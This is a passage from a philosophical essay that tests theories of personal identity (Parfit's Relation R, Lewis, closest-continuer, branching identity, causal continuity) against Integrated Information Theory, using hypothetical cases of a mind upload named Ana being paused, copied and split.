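Streams also have gaps. According to Tononi and Boly, people dream for more than two thirds of the time they are asleep. During the rest, the sleeper ceases to exist as far as she is concerned. If she stayed that way forever, they say, it would be little consolation that a friend could still see her lying there. Only a small chemical change separates dreaming from dreamless sleep, but it is enough to break up the main complex.

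On the momentary-subject view, falling asleep is no worse than staying awake. The last subject before sleep would have ended almost immediately anyway, and the first subject after waking is new in the same way that every subject is.

The stream view has more of a problem, because if a person is an uninterrupted stream of consciousness, someone new wakes up after every dreamless sleep. A review of Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that we don't think of ourselves this way when we wake up, so Dainton concludes that a self is not just a stream. He proposes that it is a system of capacities for experience. Capacities belong to the same subject if they can contribute to one unified consciousness, and a sleeper keeps them while she isn't using them.

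Combining this proposal with IIT takes some care, because IIT's structures already consist of powers, meaning what units could do to one another, whether or not they are doing it now. Tononi and Boly therefore expect a nearly silent brain to be conscious if its neurons are still ready to respond. They suggest that some experienced meditators come close to this condition in states of vast, empty awareness. In dreamless sleep, the neurons no longer have these powers as one large whole. The sleeper has only the capacity to regain them, and under IIT this capacity has no φ_s. Someone who accepts both theories should therefore say that the sleeping person still exists but no large subject does.

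IIT implies that whether there is still a subject while an upload is paused depends on how technicians pause it. If they cut the power to Ana's machine, its parts can no longer affect one another, so there is no subject. If they stop all activity in the machine but leave every unit ready to respond, there is still a subject.

Singhal and colleagues quote another footnote, in which Tononi allows that a complex can have a structure even while its state stays fixed. So Ana's machine might settle into the state that contains the four notes of Beethoven and remain there for an hour. She wouldn't feel the hour pass, because the structure would contain the same brief stretch of music throughout. It isn't clear how many momentary subjects this would involve. There is one, lasting an hour, if we count experiences by what they are like, but there are 120,000 if we count by updates.

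A machine without power resembles a sleeper, since Ana's capacities return when the power does. A stored file, by contrast, contains what engineers need to build a machine with those capacities but can't have experiences itself. If the technicians in Case A destroy Ana's machine and keep only the file for a minute, nothing has her capacity for experience during that minute. Her survival through a power cut is therefore easier to defend on Dainton's proposal than her survival through the gap between machines.

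### Can a stream branch?

The table shows who carries on according to each view. The middle column sets aside the doubts about whether IIT allows overlapping experiences.

| Case | Momentary subjects | Uninterrupted stream | Capacity for experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamless sleep | No subject carries on | Someone new wakes up | The same person wakes up |
| Power cut | No subject carries on | Someone new starts | The same person, if the hardware is intact |
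| A: two new machines | Neither | Neither, if copying breaks the stream | Neither, unless copying can transfer a capacity |
| B: original beside a copy | Neither | The original | The original |
| C: link cut | Neither half | Both halves, if a stream can branch | Both halves, if a capacity can divide |

The stream view seems to get Case B right, but if IIT is right, the original is special because its hardware units carry on. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* describes a common line of thought that someone who stays awake while a machine copies her mind keeps her stream in her own brain, so the upload must be someone new, though the essay itself favors a model on which identity branches. On IIT, successive experiences on Ana's original machine share no parts with each other or with the copy's experiences.

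In Case A, the stream view implies that Ana's stream ends on the old machine. The subject on L would find this very hard to believe. Her first experience contains the end of the melody, and she would find it as hard as anyone else to imagine that Ana's stream had ended and that she had just come into existence. If the stream view is true, she would be wrong to doubt this. Dainton's case for the view relies on what we find easy or hard to imagine about our own streams, and her situation suggests that this isn't a reliable guide.

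Case C has no such break. Both halves keep running while the technicians cut the link, so if Ana had a stream before the cut, it seems to continue into both. Dainton argues that the original subject survives fission, and that the two products are identical both to the original and to each other. He explains this by distinguishing personal time, the order of events within a life, from clock time. A time traveler who visits her younger self is in two places at the same clock time, but at different points in her life. Dainton thinks the two kinds of time also differ in fission, where personal time branches and one subject lives along both branches.

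This conflicts with IIT if "subject" has the same meaning as in the search for complexes, because the two halves host two subjects. It might still be true of persons. IIT would also count two subjects when the time traveler met her younger self, yet most people would say that only one person was in the room, because the younger traveler will grow up to be the older one. That reason doesn't apply to Ana's machine, since neither half will ever turn into the other.

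Treating Ana as a system of capacities doesn't avoid the difficulty. Bayne has argued that a system that produces experience might produce several streams at once, and Ana's machine does so after the cut if we count it as one system. If we instead group capacities by whether they can contribute to a unified consciousness, the cut leaves two groups, and we again have to ask which is Ana. The word "can" is also a problem. If the technicians are able to restore the link next week, the two halves can, in a sense, still contribute to one consciousness. They need a repair first, but a dreamless sleeper also needs a change in her brain chemistry, and Dainton would have to explain why the sleeper keeps her capacity while the halves lose theirs.

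## Adding psychological continuity

After the cut in Case C, neither half of Ana's machine has a better claim than the other to her stream of experience or to her capacity for it. Both halves also remember her life, and many people would say that these memories make them candidates for being Ana. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century think that some psychological relation makes us who we are over time. IIT has no rule for who becomes whom, so a psychological rule might fill the gap.

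### Relation R

The simplest such rule is that a later person is you if she remembers something you experienced. The encyclopedia shows why this fails. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. By the memory rule, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, so the student must also be the old woman, but by the same rule she isn't.

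Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, repairs the rule in two ways. He counts more than memory, since a direct psychological connection also holds between an intention and the later act that carries it out, or when a belief or desire persists. He calls the holding of such connections psychological connectedness, and it comes in degrees. He also allows chains. Let C(x, y) be the number of direct connections between x at one time and y at another, and let N be the number that hold over a day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Then:

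- x and y are strongly connected if C(x, y) is at least N/2.
- x and y are psychologically continuous if a chain leads from one to the other and each link in it is strongly connected to the next.

Suppose that N is 1,000 and that Ana on Monday has 1,000 connections with Ana on Tuesday. If a tenth of the remaining connections lapse each day after that, about 478 are left by the following Tuesday, which is too few for strong connectedness. But each day is still strongly connected to the next, so Ana is continuous with herself on that Monday, and by the same reasoning with herself at six. (These numbers are invented. Parfit doesn't explain how to count beliefs, and he presents the threshold of one half as a plausible claim about what is enough, not as a discovery.)

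Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause.

Joseph Butler objected that memory presupposes identity and so can't explain it, since a person can remember only experiences she had herself. Parfit answers with a broader concept, quasi-memory. You quasi-remember an experience if you seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and your apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember seeing lightning strike a bell tower in Venice. Paul did see this, so she quasi-remembers seeing it. A few memories like this don't make her Paul, because they fall far short of strong connectedness. In Ana's cases, quasi-memory lets us say that L and R both quasi-remember her childhood without first deciding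 who they are.

The cause matters because an apparent memory can be accurate by luck or hearsay. Parfit describes a climber who falls and is knocked out. A friend later tells him what he shouted just before the fall, and years afterward the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but people never remember the last moments before such a blow, so he isn't remembering it. The Narrow version of the causal requirement calls for the normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest allows any cause at all.

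Parfit thinks we needn't choose between the versions. If artificial eyes gave someone the same visual experiences as natural ones, we could argue about whether she really saw, but what she had would be just as good as seeing. This is a reasonable attitude to what is worth wanting, but it doesn't help us decide which subject is Ana, because the versions give different answers.

### Combining the two theories

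A supporter of IIT could adopt the following rule. A subject at one time and a subject at a later time belong to the same person if and only if:

1. IIT finds a large complex at each of the two times.
2. The later subject is psychologically continuous with the earlier one.
3. The continuity has the right kind of cause.
4. No other subject at the later time also meets the first three conditions.

The last condition is the non-branching clause, which we can leave out to see what difference it makes.

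Conditions 2 and 3 add facts about causal history, which nobody could calculate from IIT's cause-effect structures. Tononi and Boly hold that what an experience means to its subject depends only on the units' connections and present state, "without recourse to its history". If lightning struck a stranger's machine and left it in exactly L's state, the stranger would have the same apparent memories and cause-effect structure as L. But only L's memories would depend on anything Ana did, and Relation R takes that difference into account.

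The rule also covers sleep. Most of your beliefs this morning are ones you held last night, and according to the encyclopedia, they persisted by causing themselves to continue. A chain of connections can therefore span hours when, under IIT, there is no large subject, and someone can be the same person before and after.

On the Narrow version, neither L nor R is Ana in Case A, because both machines are new. In Case B, only the original qualifies. In Case C, both halves qualify, since each keeps hardware that already carried her psychology, so condition 4 rules them both out. The Narrow version has the odd consequence that if technicians originally made Ana by scanning a living brain, she was never the child she remembers being. It's also unclear what "normal" means for an upload. If uploads routinely moved between machines, copying might be the normal cause of their memories.

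On the Wide version, both candidates meet the first three conditions in Cases A, B and C. Condition 4 then implies that neither candidate is Ana in any of these cases, even in Case B, where one candidate runs on a machine that nobody has disturbed.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* raises the further difficulty that Relation R holds between the branches as well as along them. L at one o'clock is connected to Ana before the split, who is connected to R at two o'clock. If a chain can run backward in time and then forward, L is psychologically continuous with R.

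This would make condition 4 rule out far too much. The subject on L at one o'clock would have two continuers at two o'clock, one on her own machine and one on R, so she would be neither of them. The same would be true every hour after that, so nobody on either machine would survive from one hour to the next. The paper concludes that Parfit must accept a circular account of identity, admit that Relation R isn't survival as we ordinarily understand it, or concede that talk of people branching has no content.

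A simple repair is to require every chain to run in one direction in time, as lines of descent do. We can order the links by clock time without knowing who anyone is, so this requirement isn't circular. L and R are then each related to Ana but not to each other. Identity can't have that pattern, so the rule still needs condition 4 or a replacement.

### The branch with nobody there

In Parfit's stories, a machine builds an organic brain on Mars from a scan made on Earth. IIT presumably implies that this brain hosts a subject, so it would have experiences as well as the original person's memories. Case D separates the two, since R is a conventional computer that talks and acts like Ana but hosts no subject like her.

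It isn't obvious whether Relation R holds between Ana and this computer. The first requirement for quasi-memory is that someone seems to remember an experience. If seeming to remember is an experience, the computer has no quasi-memories, however well it describes her childhood kitchen. If seeming to remember only means storing information about the kitchen and using it in speech and action, the computer quasi-remembers as much as L does. Someone who believes IIT will find the first reading more natural for memories. But the second reading is reasonable for beliefs and intentions, because people keep theirs while unconscious.

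Either way, condition 1 prevents the computer from being Ana while it runs. It is harder to settle whether the computer can count as a rival and so prevent L from being her. Under the rule above it cannot, because the rule mentions only rival subjects. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the non-branching clause requires that no other *being* is psychologically continuous with you. If the computer is such a being, switching it on ends Ana's identity with L, even though, according to IIT, the computer contains only trivial complexes.

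There is a good reason not to count R. Philosophers introduced the clause because L and R can't both be Ana, but if R can't be Ana anyway, there is no contradiction to avoid. A very detailed biography of Ana wouldn't threaten her identity with L, and neither would the file the technicians copied her from.

But this argument assumes that lacking a subject disqualifies R, and a person in dreamless sleep lacks one too. Suppose L starts up in dreamless sleep. At noon neither machine hosts a large subject, yet only L seems to have a claim to be Ana. The relevant difference must be that L can wake up. So we should count something as a rival only if its existing hardware can support a subject like Ana. This borrows Dainton's idea that a person is a system of capacities for experience, which suggests Relation R isn't enough by itself.

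Suppose next that the computer runs for a year and technicians then copy its state onto hardware like L's. A second subject wakes up with Ana's character and memories of her childhood. If this second subject is a rival, we face the same unattractive options as when technicians start one copy an hour after the other.

The new subject seems to remember a quarrel with her sister three months ago, when the upload was running on the computer. The quarrel took place, and the computer produced everything she recalls saying. But the second requirement for quasi-memory is that someone had the experience, and if IIT is right, nobody on her side of the quarrel had an experience like it. She couldn't tell by introspection which of her memories were of actual experiences.

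How closely she is related to Ana depends on which of the two readings we use. If information and behavior are enough, the chain of psychological connections is unbroken through the year. If memories require experience, the year on the computer adds none, and her claim rests more heavily on what survives from before the split, as it would for someone waking from a coma. But unlike a coma patient's, her plans and opinions kept changing while no subject was there, so her claim would weaken the longer the computer ran.

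Case D also gives a reason to keep condition 1. Suppose L fails to start and only the computer runs. Parfit holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because Relation R is what matters. If Relation R needs no experience, Ana should be about as content with the computer as with another forty years of life, even though she would have no experiences. I think anyone who accepts IIT has to reject that conclusion. A functionalist can avoid the problem by holding that the computer does have experiences.

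### Other ways to treat two branches

Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory replaces the ban on rivals with a comparison. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) describes the approach as scoring the candidates for continuity with the earlier person and picking the best one, provided its score is acceptable. This works well in Case D. L wins if experience counts toward the score, so we don't have to decide whether the computer is a rival in principle. But someone has to choose what counts, and if only memory and character do, L and the computer tie.

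Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that Nozick allows human beings, but not persons, to divide, which may suggest that "person" is just a practical label. Slors argues that Nozick's view is a real metaphysical theory, on which things outside someone can affect who she is. A supporter of IIT can't easily object to this outside influence, just as they can't easily object to the non-branching clause.

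#### Two people who share a past

David Lewis accepted that Relation R is what matters, but he wanted to keep the common-sense idea that identity matters. He takes a person to be a series of brief stages that are all R-related to one another, to which no further such stage could be added. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, compares a person to a train, which is the longest run of cars coupled together. In Case A there are two such series, one ending on L and one on R. So two people existed all along, and they shared their stages before the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork.

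A supporter of IIT can consistently say that there was one subject on Ana's machine before the split and that there were two people, because IIT's subjects and Lewis's people are different things. Lewis's people are series of stages, and exclusion doesn't apply to series. Lewis also says that, in a sense, only one thinker was at work, since the shared stage does the thinking for both people. When Ana thinks "I hope I survive", that is a single thought belonging to two people, rather than two matching thoughts.

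They would conflict if each of the two people had to be a separate conscious subject, but Lewis doesn't require this. His stages also differ from IIT's complexes. A stage walks and talks, so it includes a body and lasts long enough to do both, while a complex is only part of a brain and may last 30 milliseconds in a given state. We would have to say that a stage contains many subjects in quick succession, or one subject that changes.

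The two counts also differ in whether they depend on the future. If the technicians cancel the split at the last minute, Lewis's view implies that Ana was one person all along, but the number of subjects today doesn't depend on what anyone does tomorrow. A theorist who knew everything about today's complexes therefore couldn't say how many people were there.

Parfit objected that Lewis's account doesn't preserve the importance of identity. Suppose L breaks down an hour after the split and R runs for decades. One of the two people then dies early, and the other's survival isn't what she wanted. Lewis replies that before the split she couldn't have wanted her own survival in particular, because she shared every thought with the other person. They could want only that at least one of them survive, or that both do, and he thinks the ordinary desire to survive amounts to the first wish in such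 a case. This seems right about what Ana can wish for today, but it's less convincing about the subject on L tomorrow, who has thoughts of her own by then and has just learned that her machine is failing.

On Lewis's view, the number of people in Case D depends on whether a person's stages must be conscious. If they must be conscious at least some of the time, there is one person, who ends up on L. If they only have to function as a mind does, two people share Ana's life, and one of them is about to lose all experience without anyone noticing.

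#### Branching identity

Some writers on uploading say that Ana continues as both L and R. Michael Cerullo defines consciousness as continuing from an earlier mind to a later one if the later mind contains at least half of the earlier mind's psychological structure and someone activates it. He bases the threshold of one half on patients who live with a single hemisphere. On his view, Ana continues as both L and R in Cases A, B and C. He would say the same of Case D, because he thinks that performing the right functions is enough for consciousness.

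Cerullo's main argument is a thought experiment in which tiny machines take over the work of a person's neurons and then return it, repeating the cycle every 30 milliseconds or less. If identity couldn't pass to the machines, one conscious being would keep replacing another in the middle of a thought, with no change in the person's behavior. Cerullo finds this absurd. But his argument relies on the assumption that a change in consciousness must affect behavior, which is false under IIT when the replacement hardware has the wrong causal structure. He also considers the possibility that we exist only for one brief experience, so that nothing is lost in the switching, but dismisses it as extreme skepticism. That view is fairly natural under IIT, so his argument has little force against someone who accepts the theory.

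Keith Wiley reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, he treats a person as a type, like a novel, and bodies as tokens, like printed copies. If L and R start in the same state, they are at first two tokens of one person. When they diverge, that person divides into two, neither of whom is the original. Wiley and Koene (2015) likewise oppose the common view that gradually replacing a brain preserves the person but scanning and copying it does not.

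IIT counts tokens, so it finds two subjects, on L and R, from the first moment, even while they are exactly alike. Wiley could reply, as Lewis could, that he is counting persons, but his choice of type causes trouble in Case D. He proposes in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that someone's memories in the felt present characterize her identity, with no requirement about the past. If IIT is right, the computer has no felt present of the relevant kind, so it fails his test despite storing the right pattern. The stranger whose machine was struck by lightning passes, although she has no connection with Ana. Cerullo's definition also leaves out the cause of continuity, so both accounts would be better with Parfit's third condition.

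With that addition, branching identity amounts to the combined rule without condition 4. The remaining dispute is whether to call the result identity. L and R can argue with each other, and one can be in pain while the other isn't, so they count as two subjects. "Ana continues as both" is clear enough if it means that both are related to her as people ordinarily are to their earlier selves.

The table uses the Wide version of Relation R and, for Case D, assumes that IIT is right about computers.

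| Approach | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-branching clause | Neither | Neither | Neither | L, if only possible subjects count as rivals |
| Closest continuer | Neither, because they tie | The original, if hardware counts | Neither, because they tie | L, if experience counts |
| Lewis | Two people all along | Two people all along | Two people all along | One person, if people must be conscious at times |
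| Branching identity | Both | Both | Both | L |

### Where Ana's memories are

All of these approaches assume that the subject and her psychology are in roughly the same place, which IIT gives reasons to doubt. Tononi and Boly think that the main complex is a dense lattice of neurons toward the back of the cortex, and that circuits involving the front of the brain support loops for attention, reasoning and memory. These loops strongly affect the main complex but aren't part of it. A loop that leaves the lattice and returns is much easier to cut than the lattice itself, so including it would lower φ_s.

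If so, much of what carries Relation R from one day to the next lies outside the subject. When Ana recalls her sister's wedding, something outside the complex triggers the experience, much as light from a photograph might. A note on her desk that says "call the bank" can also carry an intention from Monday to Tuesday. We normally count the brain's memory circuits as part of someone's mind and the note as a tool, but here both are outside the complex.

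Parfit mentions a possibility raised by Locke and Kant, that a series of souls could pass memories along like runners passing a baton. On the combined rule, IIT's subjects would take the place of the souls, and for much of the time no subject would have the memories.

Some of Ana's psychology is in the subject's own wiring. Tononi and Boly point out that once you have learned to read, you can't see the letter A as mere marks, because the concept is now part of the experience's structure. A friend's face looks familiar for the same reason. In their theory, this kind of learning changes the connections within the complex. Nobody knows how much of Ana's psychology is in those connections and how much is outside the complex.

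The proportions could determine which subject is Ana. Suppose Ben is another upload, and technicians swap the two machines' memory circuits but leave both main complexes in place. Assume that the circuits can work together after the swap, and that the usual daily number of connections is again 1,000. If 600 of Ana's connections depend on her memory circuits and 400 on the wiring of her complex, the subject on Ben's complex has 600 connections with her and the subject on her original complex has 400. The threshold is 500, so by the combined rule she is now on Ben's complex. If the figures are reversed, she has stayed where she was and has some of Ben's memories. If they are 500 and 500, she has branched, although nobody has copied or divided anything that IIT counts as a subject.

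The rule is still consistent and gives an answer for any set of numbers. But a subject who learned that her complex would be in pain after the swap would probably want to know more than where most of her memories were going. Dainton and Bayne drew this lesson from Williams's story about torture.

One response is to count only connections that run through the complex's own wiring. This would keep Ana on her own machine after the swap, but it would make her identity depend more on how she sees faces and letters than on her life story. If she forgot her marriage and her career but could still read and recognize objects, she might count as fully continuous with her earlier self. This restriction also wouldn't solve the problem of branching, because L and R both inherit the wiring of her complex exactly.

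Another response is to wait for better evidence. Tononi and Boly acknowledge that the location of the main complex is controversial and that experiments are still testing it. If the main complex includes the circuits for memory, the problem would be smaller. Engineers could also build an artificial mind whose memory was part of its main complex, but that machine would not be organized like Ana's brain.

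## Adding causal continuity

If technicians swapped Ana's memory circuits with Ben's, many people would expect her to stay with her old complex and feel whatever happened there, because that hardware never stopped working. Philosophers have developed two versions of this idea. One requires the same brain, or enough of it, to keep working. The other requires a chain in which each state of a thing causes its next state. IIT has its own analysis of causation, which its supporters might hope to use to build the second version.

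### The same working brain

Parfit gave the first version in *Reasons and Persons* and called it the Physical Criterion. Under it, a later person is you if enough of your brain has continued to exist and is now her brain, and nobody else has enough of it. "Enough" means enough to be a living person's brain, so someone who loses a hemisphere can survive.

In a 1990 book, the philosopher Peter Unger was more specific about what the brain has to keep doing. He separated a person's core psychology, such as the capacities for experience and simple reasoning, from her distinctive psychology, such as her memories and tastes. He thought she survives as long as her core psychology has a continuous physical basis. On this view, she could still exist after losing every memory, and a perfect copy of her memories in another brain would not be her.

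On this version, Ana is neither machine in Case A, the original in Case B and neither half in Case C. The Narrow version of Relation R with a clause about rivals gives the same results.

Tracking Ana by the units of her main complex failed partly because the complex shifts from moment to moment. A brain is much more stable, so the Physical Criterion accounts better for her survival in ordinary life. But under IIT, a whole brain is an extrinsic entity, which exists only for an observer. The criterion would therefore make the survival of a subject who exists in her own right depend on an extrinsic entity.

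IIT could help determine how much of the brain is enough. Tononi and Boly note that the cerebellum is highly complex and heavily connected to the cortex, yet seems to contribute nothing to experience. If a person has to be able to host a subject, enough of the brain must include the parts that can form a large complex, so transplanting only the cerebellum would not transfer a person. In the swap with Ben, this favors Ana's old complex over her memory circuits.

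Hardware can also change gradually. Parfit compares two ways a surgeon might replace a whole brain with replicas of its parts. In one, the surgeon replaces a hundredth at a time, and each new part works with the rest before the next operation. In the other, the surgeon removes everything and then puts in all the replicas. The results are the same, and Parfit finds it hard to believe that one procedure could be survival and the other as bad as death. Under IIT, the procedures do differ. If the replicas have the right causal powers and Ana stays awake, a large subject exists throughout the gradual procedure, whereas the sudden one leaves a gap with no large subject. But such a gap can't be fatal in itself if people survive dreamless sleep.

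### When each state causes the next

Sydney Shoemaker gave a reason to look at causes as well as hardware. In a 1979 paper he imagined one machine that destroys tables and another that creates them. If the first destroys a table and, at the same instant, the second happens to create an exactly similar one in the same spot, the new table is a different table, even though there is no gap in space or time. If someone had scratched the old table a moment earlier, the new one would have had no scratch.

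The new table lacks what philosophers call immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state causes its own later state. They contrast this with one thing acting on another, as when a hammer dents a table.

In Case B, the state of Ana's machine at one moment largely determines its state at the next, while the technicians' equipment acts on the copy from outside, so the original is Ana. In Case C, each half's state after the cut develops from the state of the whole just before it, so the causal chain splits and continues into both halves.

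Case A is harder. L and R pass the scratch test, because if Ana had changed her mind just before the technicians read her machine, both would have woken up with the new opinion. But this dependence is immanent only if Ana and L are the same thing. If they are two things, Ana has acted on L through a scanner. So we can't apply the test without already knowing whether L is Ana, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

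Avoiding this circle requires describing the right kind of causation without mentioning sameness. One could require the chain to stay within one piece of working hardware, but that is the Physical Criterion again. But in 1984 Shoemaker imagined a society whose members regularly transfer their brain states to new bodies and regard this as survival, and he argued that they could be right. If so, the chain in Case A may be of the right kind, and it leads to both machines.

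### IIT's analysis of what caused what

*What caused what?* (2017), by Albantakis, Marshall, Hoel and Tononi, concerns what units actually did to one another, whereas the search for complexes concerns what they could do. An analyst takes two consecutive states of a system, such as two firing patterns in a brain circuit, and identifies all the causes and effects that link them. The strength of each link, α, is the counterpart of integrated information for events.

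The requirements resemble IIT's postulates. As Tononi and Boly summarize them, the earlier event must have raised the probability of the later one, compared with what could have happened instead. The link must be irreducible, since otherwise there are two or more independent causes or effects. Every event must also have one definite cause and one definite effect, the ones with the highest α. If a state of Ana's machine can have only one effect, perhaps that effect lies on L or R but not both.

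We can test this with a toy model. In its simplest form, α compares the probability of the effect with its probability after the weakest cut:

α = log₂ [ p(effect | cause) / p_cut(effect | cause) ]

In Case A, suppose one on-off unit represents Ana's machine. The unit is on, and the technicians' equipment perfectly copies its state to one unit on L and one on R. Cutting the connection to L would leave L's unit equally likely to be on or off, so the link has a strength of log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The link to R has the same strength. We can also treat the state of L and R together as one effect. The weakest cut severs only one of the two connections, which lowers the probability that both units are on from 1 to 0.5, so the joint link also has a strength of 1 bit.

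For Case B, suppose Ana's unit keeps its own state with 90 percent reliability, and the equipment copies that state with 99 percent reliability. Case C starts with two units, one in each half. Both are on, and after technicians cut the link, each determines only its own next state.

| Case | First candidate | Second candidate | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | L: 1 bit | R: 1 bit | 1 bit |
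| B | Original: 0.85 bits | Copy: 0.99 bits | 0.85 bits |
| C | Left half: 1 bit | Right half: 1 bit | 0 bits |

Case A is a three-way tie between L, R and the joint state of both machines. If ties go to the smallest set of units, L and R remain tied, so the definite effect is still undecided between them. If ties go to the largest set, the definite effect is the joint state. No other measure based on the two connections could separate L from R, because the connections are exactly alike.

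In Case B, the demand for one definite effect selects the copy, because the technicians' equipment is more reliable than Ana's own hardware. If this were a rule about identity, Ana would leave an undisturbed machine whenever someone made a good enough copy of it, but she would stay if the scanner were less reliable.

In Case C the halves no longer interact, so a cut between them changes nothing and the joint link has no strength. There are two independent links, each with its own cause and effect. Exclusion allows both because they don't compete.

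The analysis also runs backward, and Tononi and Boly point out that causation may look different from that direction. In Case A, the states of L's unit and R's unit each have one definite cause, the state of Ana's unit. Each event must have one definite cause, but two later events can share it. We find Ana when we look back from either machine, but we find a tie when we look forward from Ana. Identity can't depend on direction like this, because if L was Ana, then Ana became L.

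### Following a causal process

A mind lasts for more than one step, so a supporter of IIT would need to join the steps. Tononi and Boly outline a way to do this, in which a causal process exists when the effects of one transition overlap, in a matching way, with the causes of the next. By tracking these overlaps forward and backward, an analyst could in principle find a process's beginning, end and borders.

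It's doubtful that a person is one such process. Tononi and Boly suggest that tracking might lead from an action back to a thought a few minutes earlier, rather than to the person's conception, and a process that starts with a thought is much shorter than a life. They explain the longer connections by analyzing "causal plasticity", which concerns how events change the connections in the brain and therefore its table of probabilities. A decision made decades ago can alter someone's brain in ways that shape what she thinks today.

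Requiring a person to continue through both her changing states and her changing connections would not single out L or R, because the technicians copy both. The connection strengths on L and R depend on what Ana learned and decided, just as their momentary activity depends on hers.

Causal processes also run from one person to another. If Ana tells her sister that the bank is closed, Ana's belief causes her sister to stay at home. Her sister is not a continuation of Ana, and the natural explanation is that only a tiny part of her sister's mind depends on Ana's, while nearly all of L's does. A rule based on causal processes therefore needs a threshold for how much must depend on the earlier mind. If we measure this by counting beliefs, memories and intentions, we are again counting Parfit's psychological connections.

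The definition also allows a process to fork. In Case A, the state of the stored file is a cause of the first states of both L and R, so an analyst who tracks forward from the file arrives at both. If she counts this as one process with two ends, two distinct subjects belong to it. If she counts it as two processes that share a beginning, Ana belonged to both before the split, much as Lewis thinks that two people shared her life. Causal chains can branch, as memories can, so a theorist who wants at most one Ana still has to add a clause about rivals.

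### Whether a file can carry Ana forward

IIT has a stricter principle about causation that might stop the chain before it reaches L and R. Tononi and Boly hold that "only what exists can cause". When someone chooses between two job offers, they say, she causes the decision and her neurons don't, because she exists in her own right and her neurons exist only for an observer. Tononi and Boly would check such a claim by asking how far the links between two brain states overlap with the main complex at each of those moments.

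The causal path from Ana's last state in Case A to the first state on L runs through a scanner, a file and a machine that writes the file to new hardware. None of these hosts a large subject. The technicians are the only large subjects involved in the transfer, and nobody thinks that the subject on L is one of them.

If every link in the chain needs a large subject at both ends, the chain breaks at the scanner, so neither L nor R is Ana. The original in Case B and both halves in Case C are unaffected. But the same requirement breaks the chain every night, because the main complex disintegrates in dreamless sleep. The requirement is also a problem while people are awake. Tononi and Boly think that someone examines her own experience by a kind of "pinging", in which some units of the main complex send signals to others through circuits at the front of the brain. Those circuits lie outside the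 complex, so part of the path from her question to her answer is also outside it.

A weaker requirement could allow the chain of causes to run through complexes of any size. IIT assigns every unit to some complex, and even the smallest complexes exist in their own right. A sleeping brain is full of them, so the chain can continue through the night. But a scanner and a file also consist of tiny complexes. If tiny complexes are enough to connect Ana in the evening with Ana in the morning, they are also enough to connect her equally with L and R.

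Most people want the causal chain to survive sleep but not to survive when a mind is stored in a file. The best grounds for treating the two cases differently come from the Physical Criterion and Dainton's account of capacities. But someone could reject both and still accept that only what exists can be a cause.

### A separate lineage for each copy

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) distinguishes sleep from storage as part of his Causal Liability Theory, a rival theory of what makes something a subject. On this theory, a candidate subject is a continuing physical process whose own choices change the conditions under which it makes later choices. These choices include perceptual judgments and updates to memory.

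Such a process has a lineage, an unbroken physical chain of causes from each stage to the next. The parts can change completely along the way, and the process can pause, as long as some physical state within it carries its organization across the pause. But if the chain breaks and someone rebuilds the process from a record stored elsewhere, a new lineage begins. In Case A, L and R therefore both have new lineages. In Case B, the original continues Ana's lineage. In Case C, where nobody uses a record, her lineage branches into two.

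Khadangi tested some of these distinctions on language models running on ordinary computers. In 12 trials with four models, he saved the state of a running process, ended the process and started another from the saved state. The successor reproduced the reference computation exactly every time. His protocol defines the restart as a break in lineage, so the experiment shows that a new lineage can be computationally indistinguishable from an old one, but it gives no independent reason to think the break matters.

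The verdict on L and R also assumes that the file is not part of the process that is Ana. A switched-off machine and a file both store her organization in physical form while nothing is happening, and according to IIT, neither contains a large subject. The causal chain leaves the process at the scanner if the process includes only her machine, but it never leaves if the process includes everything from the old machine to L.

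His "Fission Non-Identity Theorem" states that two descendants on distinct lineages are distinct subjects if both meet his conditions. The proof is short because the theory already assigns subjects to lineages. Like IIT's count, the theorem implies that L is not R, but it leaves open whether either half in Case C is Ana. Khadangi accepts that he would have to revise his approach if compelling evidence showed that one subject had survived as two independent descendants. It's hard to imagine what that evidence could be, since the descendants' testimony wouldn't settle the question.

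A supporter of IIT couldn't adopt Khadangi's whole theory, because the two theories count subjects differently. Khadangi looks for the smallest regions that meet his conditions, and he treats two connected regions as separate candidates if each would still meet those conditions with the connection cut. Each half of Ana's machine can carry on alone, so his theory suggests that there were at least two candidates before the technicians cut anything. Under IIT, there is only one subject at that point. A supporter of IIT could borrow the idea of a lineage without his way of counting, but would then have no rule for what happens to one subject when her lineage branches.

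### A state that nobody can copy

Another response is that physics prevents anyone from splitting, as Gambini and Pullin (2025) argue in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*. They think consciousness arises in an entangled quantum system linked to the brain's neurons. When particles are entangled, the whole has a definite state that the separate particles lack. One candidate they mention is a set of entangled molecules that could make neurons fire.

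Their criteria for survival include a causal connection between the earlier and later organization of the brain. They acknowledge that two later beings could both have this connection to one earlier person, so they also require the later person to continue the same sequence of quantum states. They appeal here to the no-cloning theorem, which implies that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

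The reason is fairly simple. Suppose a machine turns one particle in state |0⟩ into two such particles, written |00⟩, and turns |1⟩ into |11⟩. A particle can also be in a mixture of both, called a superposition, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must treat each part of the superposition as it would treat that part alone:

- The machine produces a|00⟩ + b|11⟩.
- Two true copies would be a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

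These are the same only if a or b is zero, so the machine fails on every real superposition.

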